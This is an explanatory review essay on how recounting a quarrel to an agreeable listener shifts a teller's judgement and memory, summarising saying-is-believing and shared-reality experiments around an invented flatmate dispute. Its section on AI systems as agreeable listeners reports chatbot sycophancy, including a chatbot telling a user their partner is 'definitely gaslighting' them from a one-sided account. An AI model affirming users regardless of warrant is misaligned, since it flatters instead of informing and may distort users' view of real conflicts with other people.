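# How Talking to an Agreeable Listener Changes a Person's Memory of a Conflict

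## What an agreeable listener is, and what it means for a memory to change

After a quarrel, people often describe it to a third person, who often takes their side. Psychologists have run experiments on such conversations, and on simpler versions of them, since at least the 1950s, at first with human listeners and more recently with AI chatbots. An agreeable listener is a person or machine that accepts the teller's side of the story, whether out of conviction, loyalty, politeness or (in a machine) training. Such agreement can change what the teller thinks about the quarrel. It might also change what the teller remembers, which is harder to test. Most experiments have measured either what tellers think or what they remember, but not both.

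An invented quarrel makes the difference easier to see. Ruth and Colin share a flat. An electricity bill for £180 goes unpaid, the supplier adds a late fee, and the two of them argue about it in the kitchen. Three facts favour Ruth:

1. In January Colin agreed to pay half of every electricity bill.
2. Ruth reminded him twice by text message before the due date.
3. Colin ran an electric heater in his room all through February.

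Three other facts favour Colin:

4. Ruth kept the bill in a drawer for nine days before she showed it to him.
5. Colin had paid the last internet bill in full, and Ruth still owed him her half.
6. During the argument Ruth called Colin a parasite in front of his sister.

That evening Ruth tells her friend Tom about it, and Tom says that Colin is taking advantage of her. A week later somebody asks Ruth what happened. Her answer favours her own side more than it would have before she spoke to Tom.

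### Judgement, memory and report

One possibility is that Ruth's judgement has changed. She can still list all six facts, including the drawer and the insult, but she weighs them differently and now puts most of the blame on Colin, where she would once have split it evenly.

Her memory may have changed instead. When she tries to write down everything that happened, she doesn't recall the drawer, or she recalls it with different details, such as two days instead of nine or four text messages instead of two.

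It is also possible that only Ruth's report has changed. She may remember the drawer but leave it out to keep Tom's sympathy. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, point out that a person may echo a listener's opinion of somebody out of courtesy without believing it. Payment can also change what people say without changing what they remember. Higgins et al. (2021), in *Shared Reality*, describe an experiment in which researchers paid people to slant a description. The participants slanted it heavily but showed no slant when they later recalled the original material.

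A researcher who wants to separate what Ruth remembers from what she chooses to report can question her in private, have a stranger ask the questions, or pay her for every correct fact. If she then mentions the drawer, she had not forgotten it. If she still leaves it out, it is more likely that she has forgotten it, though a person can also keep up a slanted story out of habit or pride.

Judgement and memory influence each other. Someone who can think of only three facts, all of them against Colin, has good reason to blame him, and someone who already blames him may search her memory mainly for his offences. But one can be biased when the other isn't. Echterhoff and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Todorov in which explicitly telling participants to suit their description of a person to the listener removed the bias from their impressions of that person but not from their memories. Echterhoff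 and colleagues measured recall partly because people can correct an opinion they suspect is biased more readily than they can correct a recollection. How harshly Ruth judges Colin therefore doesn't show whether she remembers the drawer.

### How a memory can change

Remembering is a form of reconstruction. When somebody asks Ruth about the quarrel, she builds an account from the details she has retained, her general knowledge of flatmates and bills, her present opinion of Colin, and whatever she has said and heard about the quarrel since. The result is usually adequate, but it now draws on her conversation with Tom, including her own telling of the story. *Creating shared memories in conversation*, an essay on collective memory, covers how retelling a past event affects both the listeners' memories and the speaker's own.

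People forget the details of an event faster than its gist, or short summary. After a month, Ruth's gist might be that Colin would not pay his half and she had to chase him. Facts 1 and 2 fit that gist, but facts 4 and 5 do not. If she fills the gaps in her memory with whatever suits the gist, she may remember a reminder she never sent. Tom's remark that Colin takes advantage of her gives her a gist that is shorter and more one-sided than any she might have reached alone.

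Source memory, which is memory for where a detail came from, can also fail. Suppose Tom said that Colin had probably never meant to pay. A month later Ruth may remember the words but forget that Tom said them, and she may then sincerely report that Colin admitted it.

Researchers look for such changes with two main kinds of test. In a recall test, Ruth writes down what happened, and a scorer records which of the six facts appear and in what form. A fact she leaves out may still be in her memory. In a recognition test, the researcher shows her statements, such as "Ruth kept the bill in a drawer for nine days", and she says whether each one is true. People often recognise facts they didn't recall, but a person who has turned against Colin may say yes to anything that makes him look bad. A careful test therefore includes false statements that favour each side, so that the researcher can distinguish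 better memory from a greater willingness to agree.

All these tests need a record to check the answers against. In the laboratory, the experimenter writes the story and knows every fact in it. Real quarrels rarely leave a record, and without one a researcher can only compare Ruth's account today with the one she gave last week. The comparison can show that her account has changed, but not which version is more accurate.

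### What a listener can validate

Validation is a listener's sign that he accepts a speaker's feelings, her account of events, or her actions. If Tom says it is maddening to be left with somebody else's bill, he accepts Ruth's feelings. If he says Colin has obviously been dodging her, he accepts her account of events and adds a little to it. If he says she was right to have it out with Colin, he accepts her actions. Tom could sincerely say the first while doubting her account and disapproving of the insult.

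The difference probably matters for memory. A listener who accepts Ruth's account makes a claim about what happened, which gives her material she could later mistake for her own recollection. Sympathy for her feelings contains no such claim, but it could still affect her memory indirectly, because people trust those who seem to understand them, and Ruth may give Tom's other remarks more weight.

Research on AI systems has mostly not distinguished between these kinds of validation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for affirmation of a user's actions, perspectives or self-image. In its example, a user confesses to having done something wrong, and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them. This reply contradicts the user's statement but validates the user. However, when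 Cheng and colleagues measured how common social sycophancy is, they counted only replies that affirmed or rejected an action.

Researchers measure sycophancy in widely varying ways, as Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) note in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Some count agreement with factual errors, while others count endorsement of the user's conduct in a conflict, support for the user's politics, or failure to question how the user has framed a problem. They instructed their own affirming assistant to support users' views and reasoning, but users also rated it higher than a neutral assistant on emotional support (understanding and care) and esteem support (recognition of their strengths). Because one instruction shifted several kinds of validation together, researchers could not have told which kind was responsible if users' memories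 had also changed.

### Why agreement feels like confirmation

Tom was not in the kitchen, so his agreement adds no evidence about what Colin did, yet Ruth is likely to feel surer after hearing it. The most developed explanation is shared-reality theory, which the social psychologists Hardin and Higgins set out in *Shared Reality* (1996). Shared reality is the sense that another person sees something the same way one does. Hardin and Higgins argue that an experience nobody else confirms is fleeting, "like the flicker of a firefly", but that once others recognise and share it, the person takes it for objective fact. They call this confirmation social verification.

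Echterhoff and colleagues explain the effect with two terms from research methods, reliability and validity. Agreement makes a view seem reliable, so Ruth expects that other friends would see Colin as Tom does and that she will see him the same way next month. It also makes the view seem valid, in that it now seems to describe what Colin is really like and not just her mood that evening. Ruth also comes to trust the person who agreed with her and can then rely on that person's opinions in other matters.

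People seek this both to understand the world and to be close to others, according to Higgins et al. A conversation with an agreeable friend serves both motives, since Ruth leaves it with a clearer idea of what happened and a warmer feeling towards Tom.

Much of the early support comes from experiments that Muzafer Sherif published in the 1930s. Sherif put people in a dark room with a fixed point of light, which appears to drift because the eyes move. People who judged how far it moved while alone with the experimenter each settled on their own range. In groups their estimates converged, and different groups converged on different figures. Participants denied going along with the others and said they were describing what they saw. They also kept to the group's figure when they later gave estimates in private, which suggests that more than their reports had changed. In a 1946 variant, Sperling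 told participants that any movement was entirely subjective, and 60% of them did not converge on the estimates of another participant who was secretly working for the experimenter. The 40% who did converge said they had not believed the experimenter.

The drifting light differs from a quarrel because it had no true distance for anyone to forget. Some questions about the unpaid bill also lack a definite answer, such as whether Colin was careless or calculating, but others have one, such as how long the bill lay in the drawer. Leon Festinger argued in the 1950s that people depend on others for their picture of reality mainly where physical evidence is weak. If so, Tom's agreement should affect Ruth's reading of Colin's character but not her memory that the bill lay there for nine days. Hardin and Higgins reject this division and extend their claim to all experience, even the feel of a stone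 in the hand. If they are right, even plain facts need social support to last in the mind, and her memory of the nine days is at risk too. Sherif's experiments cannot settle this, because they tested judgements of something ambiguous, not memory for facts.

A later version of the theory is more exact about when agreement counts. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009), in *Shared Reality*, name four conditions:

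- The two people must seem to have the same inner state, such as a belief or a feeling, and not merely the same outward behaviour.
- That state must be about something in particular.
- They must have come to share it for the right motives, such as wanting to understand the thing in question.
- The person must feel that the connection has succeeded.

If Tom nods while reading his phone, Ruth gets no shared reality from the nod. Shared reality depends on her experience of agreement. "Reality" in the theory's name means what feels real to her, and Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine add that people sometimes prefer less accurate knowledge when it gives them a stronger sense of knowing.

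Social verification differs from audience tuning, which means adjusting what one says about something to the listener's known opinion. If Ruth knows beforehand that Tom dislikes Colin, she may describe Colin to him as a sponger, though she would have told Colin's sister that he was forgetful. This tuning happens before Tom responds to her story, and verification happens when he confirms it. Participants in tuning experiments often later remember the subject as they described it, which psychologists call the saying-is-believing effect. However, those participants had formed no opinion of the subject before they learned what the listener thought. Echterhoff and colleagues likewise say that their research covers people who are building a view with another person's help, not people who are checking a view they already hold. Ruth already had a view when she left the kitchen, so results on audience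 tuning apply to her only in part.

### AI systems as agreeable listeners

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or affirm its user whether or not this is warranted. When a user describes a quarrel, the system usually can't tell whether agreement is warranted. Tom may have met Colin, or may ask Colin's sister about the quarrel later, but a chatbot has only Ruth's version, and if she leaves out the drawer, it can't know about it. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example of sycophancy in which a chatbot declares that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them, based on a one-sided account.

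Estimates of how many people bring such matters to an AI system depend on what the survey asks. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. A chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), gives 20% for adults under 30 and 2% for those aged 65 and over. Cheng and colleagues cite another survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. The wording probably explains some of the gap, since a person can ask how to answer an angry text message without thinking of it as emotional support.

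Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of US adult internet users had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in the previous six months. This is a broad measure, since it includes people who used a chatbot only for amusement. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, then asked 1,000 of these users more detailed questions. Of these, 38% had sought advice in the past six months on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices. That is about one in ten of all adult internet users, which is consistent with Pew's figure. More than half (53%) said they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. Fewer had talked to it about problems in their personal relationships (29%) or their relationships at work (26%). More than half (55%) agreed that AI validates their feelings, and 35% said it at times agrees with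 them too much.

Anthropic researchers sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. Roughly 6% of those conversations sought personal guidance. Relationships were the main topic in 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 4,500, which is under 1% of the filtered sample. A conversation counted as seeking guidance only if the user was asking what to do. That would exclude someone like Ruth, who may only want to tell the story and hear that she was in the right.

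## Describing a person to someone whose opinion is known

In 1978, E. Tory Higgins and W. S. Rholes published "Saying Is Believing", the first experiment to connect audience tuning with memory. Most later experiments on the saying-is-believing effect have followed its procedure.

### The 1978 experiment

*Shared-Reality Effects on Memory* (Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues, 2010) describes a procedure in which participants read a short essay about a man called Donald, whose behaviour could be taken well or badly. A man who likes to solve problems alone, for example, may be independent or aloof. Yin and Liu (2025), in *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect*, used a similar passage about a man who rarely changes his mind "even when it might be better if he did". Some readers will call him persistent and others stubborn. When Yin and Liu tested their passages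 on 100 students, fewer than 15% felt neutral about the person in any given passage, and the rest divided about evenly between liking and disliking him.

Participants then had to describe Donald, without naming him, so that a listener who supposedly knew him could pick him out from several people. The experimenters first told them whether the listener liked or disliked Donald. Those whose listener liked him wrote kinder descriptions. When participants were later asked to recall the original essay, their recollections were biased in the same direction as their descriptions. According to Echterhoff and colleagues, this happened even among participants who first tried to recall the essay two weeks later, so the bias did not depend on repeating an earlier recall.

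"Bias" here means a change in tone, because of how researchers score recall. In the more recent versions, two coders judge whether each passage of the recalled text is more or less favourable than the original, then rate the whole text from −5 to +5. Someone who read that Donald seldom changes his mind and recalls that he was pig-headed gets a negative score, even without inventing a new act. This is still a test of memory, since participants are trying to reproduce a text, but it is closer to judgement than a test of plain facts would be. In Ruth's case, the equivalent error would be remembering that Colin "dodged" the bill, rather than getting the number of days in the drawer wrong.

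Higgins and Rholes also included participants who knew the listener's opinion and expected to write a description but never wrote one. These participants showed no bias in their recall. This counted against the idea, suggested by studies from the 1950s, that merely expecting an audience with a known opinion could slant what people remember of an ambiguous text. If the result holds generally, knowing that Tom dislikes Colin won't bias Ruth's memory until she tells him the story.

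An experiment by Kopietz and colleagues makes that less certain. They gave 74 students false feedback that they were good or poor judges of other people. Only the students who believed they were poor judges slanted their descriptions towards the listener's opinion, but both groups later recalled the text in a way that matched it. Among the supposed poor judges, the tone of the description closely predicted the tone of the recall (a correlation of 0.75). Among the supposed good judges it did not (0.17), so something other than their own words must have slanted their memories. Kopietz and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that the confident students treated the listener's opinion as extra information about the man, which would be reasonable, since the listener supposedly knew him.

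The two findings conflict because the participants in 1978 who wrote nothing had heard the same sort of opinion. Telling the story probably strengthens the bias but may not always be necessary for it.

### When the opinion comes after the facts

Participants usually hear the listener's opinion before they read about the person. The opinion may therefore change how they read, so the bias could enter memory before they describe anything. Ruth, however, lived through her quarrel before she spoke to Tom. In a 1990 study by Sedikides, participants also read about the person before they learned the listener's opinion. Their private impressions of the person still shifted towards that opinion, but this was a finding about judgement rather than memory.

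In a pilot study by Kopietz and colleagues, 37 students learned the listener's opinion only after reading the text. Their recall strongly followed that opinion, with a difference of 1.24 standard deviations between the two groups.

In the main experiment, 156 students at Bielefeld University read six ambiguous passages about a man called Michael. Half learned the listener's opinion of him before reading and half afterwards. The experimenters also told some students to make their description fit that opinion. After writing their descriptions, all the students spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and then wrote down the original text as accurately as they could.

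Students who slanted their descriptions without being told to also slanted their recall, which differed by 0.95 standard deviations between those with a friendly listener and those with a hostile one. Students who were told to slant their descriptions wrote more heavily biased ones, but their recall showed no reliable bias and if anything leaned slightly the other way. Hearing the listener's opinion before rather than after reading made no detectable difference, although the experiment was large enough to have an 88% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of timing.

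The slant of the descriptions explained only part of the recall bias. When Kopietz and colleagues controlled for that slant, the listener's opinion still predicted recall, though less strongly.

The students also rated how clear a view they had of Michael. Those who had slanted their descriptions without being told to averaged 5.23 out of 7, compared with 4.78 for those who had slanted them as instructed. The difference was small and significant only on a one-sided test. Within the uninstructed group, students who had slanted their descriptions more towards the listener's opinion also tended to report a clearer view of Michael (a correlation of 0.31).

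This experiment removes one reason to think the effect could not apply to a quarrel. However, the students had known about Michael for only a few minutes when they heard what the listener thought of him, and nothing he did had harmed them.

### Brawls on film

In several experiments, participants watched an event instead of reading an essay. Kopietz, Echterhoff and colleagues (2009), in *Audience-Congruent Biases in Eyewitness Memory and Judgment*, showed students a video of a bar brawl and had them retell it to a fellow student who supposedly liked or disliked one of the men involved. Students whose listener disliked him remembered more negative information about him, held him more responsible and gave him longer penalties. This is one of the few experiments that tested both memory and judgement.

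The listener in this experiment supplied only an opinion, a general dislike of the suspect. In most research on how witnesses mislead each other, one witness passes on a specific false detail, which the other may later mistake for something he saw. Here, any negative details the students added must have come from their own retelling or their attempts to reconstruct the scene. Tom could therefore affect what Ruth remembers without telling her anything false about the quarrel, as long as she knows whose side he is on.

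The effect disappeared when the listener was a student from a different field of study. Kopietz and colleagues attributed this to speakers wanting less to reach a common view with such a listener. If so slight a difference between two students is enough to prevent the effect, results with one listener may be a poor guide to results with another.

*Talking about visually perceived events* (Hellmann, Echterhoff and colleagues, 2011) reports two further experiments with film. The first used a silent video of a person behaving ambiguously. In the second, participants watched two people in a bar brawl and described it to a listener who had a view about who was responsible. This second experiment comes closest to Ruth's position because the listener's opinion concerned blame for a conflict, not just one man's likeability. In both experiments, participants' descriptions and later recall shifted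 towards the listener's view. The slant in the descriptions statistically accounted for the effect on recall. In the brawl experiment, the more strongly participants felt that they and the listener saw the matter the same way, the more closely their recall followed their description.

An experiment in Hellmann's doctoral thesis, *Verbalization and Communication Effects on Mental Representations and Judgments*, suggests that how abstractly people describe an event may affect how they remember it. Saying that Colin is unreliable, for example, is more abstract than saying that he did not pay the bill, because it covers his character as well as the bill. Participants who had described events abstractly also remembered them abstractly, but only when they had written for someone from their own group. If the same thing happens in ordinary conversation, Ruth might tell Tom that Colin is a sponger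 and later remember that word better than the incidents that led her to use it.

All these participants were bystanders, whereas a person who has been in a fight has more to remember and more reason to remember it in a particular way.

### Whether the facts were too weakly learned

A sceptic might argue that the saying-is-believing effect is a mix-up between two short texts. Participants read an essay about Donald once, had no reason to care about him, and then wrote their own description of him. When they tried to recall the essay, they may have retrieved the description instead. Echterhoff and colleagues themselves list reasons why the description should be easier to remember: it is more recent, participants produced it, and writing it resembles the later task of writing down what they recall. If the sceptic is right, the effect tells us little about a quarrel that Ruth took part in and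 has gone over in her head all evening.

The best evidence against weak learning as the only cause of the mix-up comes from the students who were told to slant their descriptions. They had also read the text only once, and they gave the most biased descriptions, so weak learning alone should have produced the largest memory bias in them. They showed no memory bias, and neither did the participants who were paid to slant a description.

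A sceptic could reply that people who slant a description on instruction know it is unfair and can set it aside when recalling the original, while people who slant it without quite noticing don't know to do this. Kopietz and colleagues considered a related possibility, that the instructed students had overcorrected for their own bias. If so, the students with the most slanted descriptions should have recalled the text with the opposite slant, and they did not. But students could have discounted their descriptions without overcorrecting, so this result does not rule out the sceptic's explanation.

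Kopietz and colleagues also counted how many points from the original text each student recalled correctly. If poor memory caused the bias, students who recalled fewer points should have been more biased, but they found no such relation in either experiment (correlations of 0.09 and 0.05). In a 2008 experiment, the bias similarly did not depend on how well people could tell the original text from their own message. These comparisons only cover people who had read the text once, so they cannot show what would happen to people who knew it thoroughly. A student could also recall every point correctly and still make Michael sound slightly mean, because the coders accepted "tries to avoid spending money" as an accurate version of "tries to save money".

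The films have one advantage over essays, because there is no original text to confuse with the description. But Echterhoff and colleagues cite research in which people who described something they had seen later remembered their words better than what they saw. A description might therefore displace the memory of a film at least as easily as the memory of an essay.

Weak learning does not produce the effect by itself, but it may still be necessary for it. To test this directly, researchers could have participants study the passages until they could reproduce them without error, and only then tell them the listener's opinion. If the bias still appeared, it would be much more plausible that it also affects memories of personal conflicts.

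Kopietz and colleagues conclude that participants could no longer reach the original information even when they wanted to, but a free-recall test shows only that they did not produce it. *How interpersonal communication affects communicators' memory*, later work by the German research group FOR 2812, reports a reaction-time task in which participants responded faster to character traits that matched the listener's opinion than to those that did not. This difference was larger in people who reported a stronger sense of shared reality. The result suggests that the unfavourable reading of Donald comes to mind first, while the original behaviour may still be in memory. A recognition test would help to show how much of it people can still retrieve.

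### Typing and talking face to face

In the usual experiment the listener is imaginary and the participant only types. Yin and Liu tested whether a real listener in the same room would change the result. They recruited 80 students at Tianjin Normal University and excluded ten who strongly suspected the set-up. The listener liked the people described by 34 of the remaining 70 students and disliked those described by the other 36. Each student described one person by typing and another face to face, and each description covered seven ambiguous passages.

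The listener was one of two experimenters posing as a fellow participant. In face-to-face sessions, the listener sat 50 centimetres away and could not speak, but could react with gestures and facial expressions that suited the supposed opinion. After a three-minute task, the students heard that the listener had identified the right person. This confirmation can itself affect whether the memory bias appears. The students then recalled the original passages. Yin and Liu's average ratings, on the scale from −5 to +5, were as follows.

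| | Typed | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Description, listener likes the person | 1.24 | 2.15 |
| Description, listener dislikes the person | −1.40 | −0.60 |
| Difference | 2.64 | 2.75 |
| Recall, listener likes the person | 1.70 | 3.17 |
| Recall, listener dislikes the person | −2.10 | −0.59 |
| Difference | 3.80 | 3.76 |

Yin and Liu's table suggests that the listener's opinion influenced students' memory about equally whether they typed or met face to face. The difference in recall between a friendly and a hostile listener, which measures that influence, was almost the same in both settings. Students were also more favourable face to face whatever the listener thought, by about one and a half points in recall. Yin and Liu conclude instead that typing makes the effect stronger when the listener is hostile and that meeting face to face makes it stronger when the listener is friendly. They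 measured how far each rating lay from zero, and a general shift towards favourable ratings moves positive ratings away from zero and negative ratings towards it, which looks like two opposite effects.

Yin and Liu attribute the harsher tone of the typed accounts to visual anonymity, which they think makes people less restrained. Another possible explanation is that the students were more pleasant face to face because they expected to rate each other afterwards and discuss the conversation in an interview, whereas they expected no further contact with the listener when typing.

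The size of the effect calls for some caution. The recall ratings of the two groups differed by roughly four standard deviations, about four times the difference that Kopietz and colleagues found among their uninstructed students. Recall was also more slanted than the descriptions, although the slant is supposed to come from the descriptions. The students' answers to questionnaires on shared reality had almost no relation to how far their recall lay from zero. That fits poorly with shared-reality theory, though distance from zero is a crude measure of the listener's influence. The study is better evidence that the effect occurs in both settings than of how large it is in either. The effect did not depend on seeing the listener's face, which makes the finding useful for people who type their troubles into a chatbot.

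### How secure the effect is

In 2005, Echterhoff and colleagues cited five papers that had replicated the saying-is-believing effect, three of them with Higgins as an author. Much of the later work comes from Higgins, Echterhoff and their collaborators, but researchers outside that group, including Yin and Liu, have also found the effect. Todorov found in *Communication effects on memory and judgment* that the listener's opinion changed people's descriptions, which in turn accounted for changes in both memory and judgement. Studies have found the effect with essays and films, and in Chinese and German students.

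The memory bias has also failed to appear in many conditions. Echterhoff and colleagues had students describe an employee either to a student temp or to a member of the company's board. The students adjusted their descriptions for both, but only those who had written for the temp showed a memory bias. The researchers attribute this to students trusting an equal more readily. In *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins report other experiments in which German participants' memories did follow the opinion of a Turkish audience when it consisted of three people who all agreed.

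These absences mostly fit shared-reality theory, so they are not failed replications in the ordinary sense. But the theory is flexible enough that if the board member had produced the stronger bias, researchers could have attributed it to her greater authority. A prediction about which listeners people trust is more convincing when researchers state it before seeing the results.

No meta-analysis of the whole literature seems to exist. Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins pooled the experiments in their own paper and found a larger memory bias when the audience had more expertise, when its members agreed, and when participants had written a message tuned to that audience. Most studies in this field are small, and small studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, so the published effects are probably larger than the true ones. The basic finding is still fairly secure. After describing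 an unfamiliar person to a trusted listener, people recall ambiguous behaviour in a tone that matches the listener's opinion of the person described.

It is less clear what happens when the speaker already has a firm opinion. FOR 2812 planned experiments in which participants first think through their own judgement, tell it to an earlier listener, or hear a group confirm it. The researchers expected participants who became more confident in these ways to be less influenced by a new listener. They also planned to test memory for participants' own behaviour, and expected people with something to protect to be especially resistant when they were sure of their view. That would make it hard for a critical friend to change how Ruth remembers calling Colin a parasite, but Tom agrees with her, so she has nothing to resist.

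## When the listener's confirmation decides what is remembered

Yin and Liu told all their students that the listener had identified the right person. In three experiments with 258 students at the University of Cologne, Echterhoff and colleagues found that this feedback can determine whether a memory bias appears at all.

### One description, two outcomes

In the first experiment, 65 students began with the usual procedure. They read an ambiguous text about a student called Michael, then described him to another student, Armin, who supposedly liked or disliked Michael and had to pick him out from about 30 people. After an unrelated ten-minute task, the experimenter told about half the students that Armin had identified Michael and told the rest that he had not. All the students then tried to recall the original text.

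The students had slanted their descriptions towards Armin's opinion. On the usual scale from −5 to +5, the descriptions averaged 1.00 when he liked Michael and −0.86 when he disliked him. Among students who heard that Armin had succeeded, recall was similarly slanted, averaging 0.84 and −0.63, a difference of 1.23 standard deviations. Among those who heard that he had failed, the averages were 0.16 and 0.00, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Armin's opinion had a reliably larger effect on memory after success than after failure (F(1, 61) = 5.44, p < 0.05).

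The timing of the news matters because earlier explanations attributed the bias to the writing itself. Someone who describes Michael as stingy has chosen a loaded word and gone over the facts that fit it, so those facts may come to mind more easily later. But all the students finished writing before they heard how Armin had done, and the experimenters assigned the outcomes at random, so both groups had the same opportunity to rehearse a slanted version. If writing one were enough to bias memory, the bias should have appeared whether Armin succeeded or failed. Since it did not appear in both cases, writing is not sufficient, though it may still be necessary.

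Students who heard that their listener had failed to identify the person they described recalled the original text without a detectable slant, although they had just written a slanted version of it. They must still have remembered enough of the original to do so, which counts against Kopietz and colleagues' conclusion that people who tune a description can no longer retrieve the original information. Echterhoff and colleagues argue that people use their description to reconstruct the text only if they consider the description a fair account of the person. If that is right, Ruth may retain both a fuller and a more one-sided version of the quarrel, and Tom's reaction may affect which one she relies on. The closest equivalent to a failed identification would be Tom saying that her account doesn't sound like the Colin he knows.

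### A fellow student or a trainee hairdresser

The news of failure was in effect a rejection, and that alone may have made the students abandon their descriptions. The second experiment, with 66 students, therefore gave no feedback and varied who Armin was. Some students heard that he studied at their own university, which made him an in-group listener (a member of their own group). Others heard that he was training at a nearby hairdressing school, which made him an out-group listener. After testing several out-groups, the researchers chose trainee hairdressers because students liked them least and felt least similar to them, yet still slanted descriptions to suit them.

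The students' recall followed Armin's opinion when he was a fellow student, with a difference of 1.21 standard deviations, but not reliably when he was a trainee hairdresser. The contrast between the two listeners was significant (F(1, 62) = 4.55, p < 0.05). However, the students may also have slanted their descriptions less for the trainee. The gap between favourable and unfavourable descriptions was 2.24 points for the trainee and 3.21 for the fellow student. The difference between these gaps was not significant, but with so few participants it may still be real, and it could explain part of the weaker memory bias.

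Nobody told these students whether Armin had identified Michael, but 64 of the 66 assumed that he had. Those who wrote to a fellow student showed about as much memory bias as people in the first experiment who were told they had succeeded. Being told of success may therefore add little when people already assume that the listener has understood them. Ruth may not need Tom to tell her she is right, as long as he says nothing to make her doubt it.

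The third experiment, with 127 students, varied both Armin's group and the feedback. The table gives the average slant of recall in all three.

| | Armin likes Michael | Armin dislikes Michael | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, success | 0.84 | −0.63 | 1.47 |
| Experiment 1, failure | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Experiment 2, fellow student | 0.91 | −0.82 | 1.73 |
| Experiment 2, trainee | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
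| Experiment 3, fellow student, success | 1.22 | −0.72 | 1.94 |
| Experiment 3, fellow student, failure | −0.13 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
| Experiment 3, trainee, success | 0.28 | −0.57 | 0.85 |
| Experiment 3, trainee, failure | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.03 |

In the third experiment, feedback again changed how strongly Armin's opinion affected recall (F(1, 119) = 8.37, p < 0.01), but whether he was a fellow student or a trainee made no reliable difference. When the feedback indicated success, the memory bias was 1.40 standard deviations with the fellow student and 0.62 with the trainee, though the bias with the trainee fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). When the feedback indicated failure, there was almost no bias with either listener.

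Just under 100 students across the two feedback experiments heard that Armin had failed. With that many students, a remaining bias larger than about half a standard deviation is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

### Trust in the listener's judgement

In the second and third experiments, before the recall task, the students rated from 1 to 7 how trustworthy Armin's judgement of other people was. In the second experiment, the ratings averaged about 4.5 for the fellow student and 3.9 for the trainee. In the third, they averaged about 4.6 after success and 3.5 after failure. Shared-reality researchers call trust in someone as a source of knowledge "epistemic trust" and treat it as a sign that the speaker has achieved a shared reality with the listener.

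Echterhoff and colleagues then tested whether feedback affected memory through trust. In the third experiment, feedback predicted how far recall leaned towards Armin's opinion (standardised coefficient 0.25). When they added trust to the analysis, the coefficient for feedback fell to 0.15 and was no longer significant, while trust remained a significant predictor (0.20). The indirect path from feedback through trust to memory was just significant (p < 0.05). In the second experiment, the corresponding path from Armin's group through trust to memory was not significant (p = 0.09). The students' mood did not explain the bias in either experiment.

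Trust also affected how closely recall followed the description. In the third experiment, the correlation between the two was 0.44 among students with high trust in Armin and 0.01 among those with low trust.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on feedback because the researchers measured trust but did not manipulate it directly. The trust ratings also do not explain why, after success, the memory bias was less than half as large with the trainee as with the fellow student, even though students trusted the trainee slightly more. That difference may be due to chance.

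A simpler possible explanation is that students treated Armin's response as evidence about both the description and Armin himself. Armin knew Michael, so if he could not recognise him from the description, the description was probably poor, and a sensible student would rely on it less when recalling the text. She might also conclude that Armin was a poor judge of people. Neither conclusion requires her to feel that she and Armin share a view. Echterhoff and colleagues reject the idea that failure merely punished students for their descriptions, since that would give students no reason to trust Armin less. But their experiments cannot rule out this simpler explanation.

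### Messages that reach the wrong person

Later experiments changed the connection between speaker and listener without casting doubt on the description. In *Adjusting shared reality*, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins (2013) told participants that a description meant for a member of their own group had gone by mistake to a member of another group. The memory bias disappeared, and in a further experiment it disappeared even though the unintended recipient belonged to the participant's own group.

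These results suggest that the bias depends on a connection with the particular person the participant was writing for. They are hard to explain as a sensible response to evidence, because a description is just as accurate when the wrong person reads it, and the intended listener's opinion is still as informative as before.

In another experiment from the same paper, an out-group listener correctly identified the person participants had described. Participants showed a memory bias when the listener personally told them about this success, but not when the experimenter did.

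One objection to the evidence from misdirected messages is that learning a stranger has received the message may remind the writer how carefully she tailored it to someone else's taste. She might then discount the slant because she has noticed it, not because she has lost a connection with that person.

Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009) had proposed another test. After participants had written their descriptions, researchers would tell them that the experimenter had given them the wrong information about the listener's opinion, but that the listener had still identified the right person. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine expected the bias to shrink or vanish.

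Such a test would distinguish a listener who understands from one who agrees. Correctly identifying the person described does not show whether the listener agrees, since Armin could recognise Michael from a harsh description and still think it unfair. Tom might likewise understand exactly what Ruth means and disagree with her.

### Two listeners with opposite opinions

People often tell the same story to listeners on different sides. Ruth might complain to Tom and then give Colin's sister a milder account. Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022), in *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, tested a similar situation with 151 Columbia University students, after excluding 36 others who doubted the set-up.

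The students read four favourable, four unfavourable and four ambiguous passages about a man called James. They then described him once to a student who liked him and once to a student who disliked him, in random order. About ten minutes later they heard that one listener had identified James and the other had not, and wrote down what they remembered of the original passages.

The students slanted each description to suit its listener. Their recall then leaned towards the view of the listener who had succeeded. It averaged 0.66 when that listener liked James and −0.01 when that listener disliked him (F(1, 147) = 7.45, p = 0.007). The order of the two descriptions made no reliable difference.

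Each student had written both a kind and an unkind description of James, so writing alone cannot explain why some later remembered him more favorably and others less so. The effect was only about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly a third of the effect in the Cologne experiments after success with a fellow student. It may have been smaller because the facts about James were clearly good or bad, which left less room for interpretation, and because the two descriptions partly offset each other.

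This study fits the usual account less well in other respects. In most experiments with a single listener, the slant of the description statistically accounts for at least part of the slant in recall. In this study, it accounted for none. Pinelli and colleagues suggest that giving two opposite descriptions is like giving none, so the students adopted the successful listener's opinion directly. But they did not measure trust, and they acknowledge that news of success might have made one listener and the matching description come to mind more easily, although in that case the description should have predicted recall.

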